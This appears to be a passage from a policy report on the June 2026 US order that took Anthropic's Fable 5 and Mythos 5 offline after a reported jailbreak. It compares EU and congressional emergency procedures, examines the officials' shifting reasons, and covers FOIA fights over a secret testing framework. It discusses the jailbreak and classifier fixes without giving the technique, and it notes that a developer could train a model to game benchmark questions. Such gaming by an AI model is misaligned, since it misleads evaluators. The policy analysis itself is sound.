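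The Anthropic letter makes the framework look less voluntary. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that developers who stay outside the order's process now know that BIS can restrict who gets their models. A developer that declines to take part breaks no rule, but it could receive an is-informed letter. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

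### The European Union's procedure

The European Union has a law designed for this situation. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Articles 90 to 93 describe the steps that can lead there:

1. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission's AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU. The panel has to give the facts and its reasons.
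2. The Commission can demand documents and information from the developer.
3. The AI Office can evaluate the model to investigate such risks, and the Commission can appoint independent experts for the job. It can demand access through the programming interface or even to the source code.
4. The Commission can then request measures from the developer "where necessary and appropriate".

The Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk if the evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Article 93 does not repeat this condition for restricting or withdrawing a model, although those measures are harsher. The Commission would probably still need at least as much evidence, because EU law requires its measures to be proportionate. It would also have to explain why a patch wasn't enough.

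The developer must receive the exact grounds for the measure and at least ten working days to respond, unless the matter is too urgent. It can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding in place of a stricter measure. Anthropic's promises to Lutnick at the end of June served a similar purpose, but the company made them after its models had been offline for more than two weeks.

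This procedure would produce a much better record than the June letter did, but it could be too slow for a jailbreak that attackers are already using. Each step can take weeks, and the law has no separate emergency order for general-purpose models. Under the act's original timetable, the Commission's powers began on 2 August 2026, so it couldn't have used them against Fable 5 in June.

### Three proposals in Congress

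By early December, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating advanced AI models, but none was law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in what the government must show first.

| Proposal | What happens before a model is blocked |
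|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | A developer needs approval before release, so a model stays off the market until it is approved |
| SAFE AI Act | The government tests models against its own safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block a release that seems unacceptably dangerous |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | The Commerce Secretary makes a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk", or a preliminary one for a short-term order |

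Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act puts the burden of proof on the developer. Independent verification organisations, rather than the government, would do the testing. Examining the model in advance avoids a rushed argument on the day of a shutdown. But a licence is of limited help when a new jailbreak appears after it is issued, since the examiners may never have seen the technique.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or used them internally. If such evaluators had been working at Anthropic in June, they could have rerun Amazon's prompts themselves and looked up the classifier's decisions. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, but the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

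Representative Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act since the summer, and Hashim and colleagues call the new version the least prescriptive of the three. The July version, which Trahan developed with Jay Obernolte, contains the most detailed emergency procedure, described in Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The Secretary could restrict a model for 45 days on a preliminary determination, after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too imminent. A longer restriction would need a full written finding and expire after 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding.

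Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. The June restriction lasted eighteen days, so it would have fit within the 45-day limit. Under these rules, officials could have acted just as quickly, but they would have had to tell Anthropic what they had found and what would end the restriction.

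Officials would also have had to show much more than a working jailbreak. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. For a cyberattack, the model would have to contribute materially by giving help that isn't publicly available, or by carrying out the attack without meaningful human oversight. A few vulnerabilities in open-source code don't establish such a risk. Officials would have needed evidence of what else the technique could make the model do, such as produce a working attack on software that hospitals or power companies depend on.

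This emergency procedure would have been the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials might still have been able to issue an is-informed letter if they cited a different danger, such as ordinary spying by a foreign army.

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would also have complicated Anthropic's main defence. It excludes risks from information that people can already find in much the same form, but only in "a source other than a foundation model". The exclusion would therefore cover advice that also appears in a hacking tutorial on a public website, but not advice available elsewhere only from a model such as Kimi K2.7. Anthropic could still have argued that help available from several public models is "publicly available" under the main definition, but the bill doesn't settle whether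 that argument is correct.

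## Why was the reason for the Fable 5 order hard to state?

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Secretary to state the basis for an order. In June, officials and their associates gave at least six reasons for restricting Fable 5 and Mythos 5, mostly through reporters:

| Reason | Who gave it | On the record? |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak of Fable 5 | White House adviser David Sacks, in a post on X on 13 June | Yes |
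| The abilities of any model at Mythos's level | An administration official | No |
| Government systems not yet secure enough | An administration official | No |
| Diversion to foreign military intelligence | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, in the letter of 12 June | Yes, but in a private letter that reporters obtained |
| Distrust over who had received Mythos | Unnamed sources, and the White House without a named speaker | No |
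| Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding | A senior administration official | No |

Sacks gave his account under his own name, but it may not have been first-hand. In the post shown by Tom's Hardware, he said it was what he believed after talking with people inside and outside government. Lutnick signed the order but did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would make possible, as Harvard Law Review points out.

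### What officials told reporters

On the night of the order, an administration official said that Commerce had acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, according to Axios' *Scoop*. The official added that the model had to stay locked down until the government had better protected its national security systems against attack, which might take a few weeks. The official gave two separate reasons, because patching Fable 5 and protecting government systems are different tasks, and doing one wouldn't accomplish the other.

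An official also told Axios that anything at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration. On that view, Anthropic's models needed government approval whether or not anyone had jailbroken them.

The jailbreak doesn't easily explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Anthropic had already lifted that version's cybersecurity safeguards for its vetted users, so they didn't need a jailbreak to get help with hacking. The government's distrust over who those users were explains it better. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, report that the government had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected that one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications company, had ties to China.

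According to a source close to Anthropic, Anthropic quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm when the government asked. Some news accounts identified the firm as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. The Post also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If that is right, Amazon's report may have triggered an order that some officials already wanted.

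*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the order came partly from suspicions that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House hadn't raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls.

A senior official quoted in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) accused Anthropic of "recklessness". Axios' *They screwed us* reports an official's complaint that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. That is a weak reason to restrict one company, since no leading developer can rule out jailbreaks. The complaint that Anthropic at first refused to act on Amazon's report is more specific, but a source close to the company denied that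 it had refused to resolve the issue.

On 19 June, President Trump said that Anthropic was not a national security threat and had "behaved very responsibly" after the order, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn't See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026). The officials were complaining about what Anthropic did before the order, so his statement doesn't contradict them. But it makes recklessness a poor explanation for keeping the controls in place for another eleven days.

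### What Anthropic knew

Anthropic says it received a letter that lacked specific details and heard spoken evidence of one potential narrow jailbreak. It therefore argued that the jailbreak was minor and gave attackers nothing new, which addressed only one of the six reasons. This defence couldn't reassure an official worried about unprotected government networks or a telecommunications company in Seoul, and such an official might easily have taken it as a refusal to listen.

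*How the world's top AI models were revived* (Axios, 2026) gives a fuller account of the telephone calls, from an unnamed US official. Lutnick called Amodei on 12 June at Trump's direction and said that Anthropic had to resolve the issue fast and that a letter imposing export controls was on its way. After receiving the letter, Amodei realised that Anthropic would have to take the models offline and called back. Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

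If this account is accurate, officials used a rule about foreigners to take two models off the market for everyone. To explain the order fully, they would then have had to say why Americans should lose access too, and the risk of diversion to foreign armies is only an indirect reason for that.

### A different way out for each reason

Anthropic needed to know the reason mainly because it determined what the company had to do next:

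| Reason | What should end the restriction | What had happened by 1 July |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | A patch, with an outside check that it works | Anthropic trained a new classifier, and government researchers tested it |
| Mythos-level abilities | Limiting access to vetted users, perhaps until other tools catch up | Mythos 5 returned to named organisations, but Fable 5 returned to everyone |
| Unprepared government systems | The government finishes protecting them | No official appears to have announced this |
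| Diversion | Evidence that the foreign agencies can't easily get access | Lutnick cited an evaluation of "diversion risks" but published no details |
| Distrust over access | A list of users that the government accepts | Lutnick attached a list to his letter of 26 June |
| Recklessness | Commitments, with a penalty for breaking them | Anthropic made commitments, and Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls |

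A mixture of reasons fits the sequence in which the models came back better than any single reason does. If the jailbreak had been the only problem, officials could have left Mythos 5 alone. If they had objected to Mythos-level abilities in any public product, a classifier aimed at one technique shouldn't have been enough to restore Fable 5 worldwide. The list dealt with who could use Mythos 5, the classifier dealt with the gap in Fable 5's safeguards, and the commitments dealt with officials' distrust of the company.

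Lutnick's letters don't settle what the reason was. On 26 June he wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Mythos 5 is the version with fewer safeguards, so he probably meant the checks on who could use it. He also credited Anthropic with "significant progress" on the models' risks, according to Fortune (2026), but the published excerpts don't identify those risks. Axios, which saw the letter, found it unclear how Anthropic had dealt with the jailbreaking concerns.

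On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls after his department evaluated the diversion risks "now presented" by the two models (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The word "now" suggests that the risks had fallen since 12 June, but he didn't say why. No passage that reporters have quoted from either letter mentions a jailbreak.

Lutnick also wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove (2026). AI researchers use "alignment" to describe whether a model behaves as people intend. Lutnick may have used the word in that sense, or he may have meant that Anthropic was now cooperating.

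The best evidence that Anthropic had to pass a technical test is the unnamed official's account to Axios. According to the official, CAISI and the NSA judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate, Anthropic made further fixes, and the heads of various agencies then gradually approved them. Nobody has published the standard that the first version failed and the final version met.

Officials' public and private demands also differed. Sacks wanted the controls lifted once Anthropic patched the jailbreak. But according to press accounts summarised by Herrera and Nolan, officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, a standard that Reddie calls unattainable. Officials evidently accepted imperfect guardrails, since the new classifier's block rate is just over 99%, but another developer can't tell whether 95% would have been enough.

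### Obstacles to a precise public reason

A detailed description of a jailbreak can help others repeat it. This risk was smaller than usual in June because the public couldn't use Fable 5 for most of the month. A description could still have helped someone after 1 July if the patch was weak, or immediately if the technique worked on another company's model. But Katie Moussouris, the outside expert who reviewed Amazon's report for Anthropic, had already described the technique in public, as Fortune (2026) reported on 15 June. After that, officials protected little by refusing to confirm even the type of finding.

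Some of the evidence may have been classified. If an intelligence source had told the government that a Chinese group was using Mythos, publishing the details could have exposed that source. But officials can often publish a conclusion without revealing its source. In a letter of 3 August released by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), five Democratic senators asked for an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary.

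Classification explains only part of the silence. Days before the order, Gizmodo relayed a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the June executive order. CAISI was the obvious body to publish a technical summary, but it had apparently been told not to.

Officials also had no agreed scale of severity. If they called the jailbreak a threat and Anthropic called it minor, nobody could measure how much the two assessments differed. But officials didn't need a scale to describe what the jailbroken model had done and which other models had failed at the same tasks.

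The senators asked how the administration would distinguish "isolated jailbreaks, remediable vulnerabilities, and capabilities that create unacceptable risk". Even this rough division would have helped in June. If officials had called the finding an isolated jailbreak, Anthropic would have known to work on a patch. If they had objected to the model's capabilities, Anthropic could have stopped arguing about Amazon's report and started discussing who should have access to the model.

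Officials also had a legal reason to be vague. Lutnick had to fit the order to provisions written for other dangers. If he had written that he feared ordinary criminals, whom the military-intelligence provision doesn't cover, a company challenging the order could have quoted him in court.

Distrust would have been even riskier to put in writing, because an order that cited Anthropic's attitude would have looked like a punishment, especially while the company was suing the Pentagon. Sacks and a White House official both denied that the order was connected to that dispute. Lutnick could still have kept the legal grounds in the letter and attached a technical explanation, but the explanation would have had to support those grounds.

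The officials may never have agreed on a single reason. Commerce, the Treasury, the NSA, the national cyber director and the White House science office took part in the technical talks. Bessent worried mainly about cyberattacks on the financial system, while national security agencies were uneasy about how many companies had Mythos. People with such different concerns can agree to restrict a model without agreeing on why, leaving no precise reason they would all accept.

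### What the government could have disclosed

None of these obstacles prevented officials from publishing a short notice. Four pieces of information would have been especially useful, and most carry little risk:

| Information | Would it help an attacker? | Public by early December? |
|---|---|---|
| Severity level | Very little, though a high level would show that the technique is worth looking for | No |
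| Name of the evaluator | No, unless the agency's involvement is itself secret | Partly. A Commerce official named CAISI as the department's assessor, and an unnamed official said that CAISI and the NSA had judged the fixes |
| Comparison models | Naming the ones that failed wouldn't, but naming one that succeeded could direct attackers to it | Anthropic named eight. The government has named none |
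| Conditions for lifting the order | No, if they leave out the technique | Anthropic's commitments, but no technical threshold |

To use invented figures, a notice might have included CAISI's finding that the reported jailbreak was of high severity, based on tests on 20 cybersecurity tasks. It might have listed by name three widely available models that could not do 15 tasks that Fable 5 completed. It might also have included a commitment to end the restriction when new safeguards block at least 99% of 500 varied attempts and the remaining answers give an attacker no significant help.

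An attacker would learn nothing from this about how to carry out the jailbreak. Anthropic would know what it had to achieve, and outside experts could object if CAISI had left out an obvious comparison model.

Officials may not have had such results on 12 June. The US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it became clear that someone had to address the issue, which could mean before or after the order. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler suggested in his July testimony that an evaluation came before the order. If the tests came later, officials could have said in a notice that the finding was unconfirmed and promised results within a week. That would have sounded less impressive than "national security threat", but people could have judged whether a temporary shutdown was reasonable on that evidence.

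### Disclosures since June

The government has published very little about the June evidence since Kessler's testimony. The five senators gave the administration 30 days to answer nine requests, including one for its criteria for imposing and lifting restrictions. The administration appears not to have replied publicly, though it may have done so privately.

In early August, the White House finished the voluntary testing framework required by the June executive order and decided not to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing people briefed on the framework, that it covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". The framework excluded open models, which anyone can download, although The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported soon afterwards that the administration was considering adding them.

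The Next Web reported that the tests of cyber capabilities and the threshold for deciding which models the framework covers are classified. The framework was not classified, but an official said that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. That distinction seems right, because a developer who knew the test questions could train a model to do well on them, while knowing who runs the test and how a company can appeal would not help anyone cheat.

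Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued to enforce the request, as Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, explains. In September it narrowed the request to four kinds of record:

- the text of the framework;
- the terms on which AI companies take part in GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse;
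- documents naming the "trusted partners" who get models early;
- records of the legal authority for the framework and the clearinghouse.

On 30 October, the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which total 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in November that the government had declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. Of the 30 records, 28 are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model. The government says it drew the names from confidential customer lists, which is a plausible reason to withhold them.

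The government's case for withholding the framework is harder to assess. It withheld the seven-page text, dated 31 July, partly under the exemption for classified national security information, although the framework was reportedly still unclassified in August. Officials may have classified it later, or the text may include the secret thresholds. If it does include them, one would expect officials to black them out and release the rest, but they say they can't reasonably separate any part for release.

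They also cited protections for presidential communications and internal deliberations. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed a separate request, had already argued to The Daily Signal that the agencies involved don't have executive privilege.

No court appears to have published a ruling on the refusal by early December. Even a complete victory for Protect Democracy might not reveal why officials acted in June, because its narrowed request doesn't cover the technical evidence behind the order. The framework could show how the government plans to assess the next model, including whether a developer can see the evidence against it.
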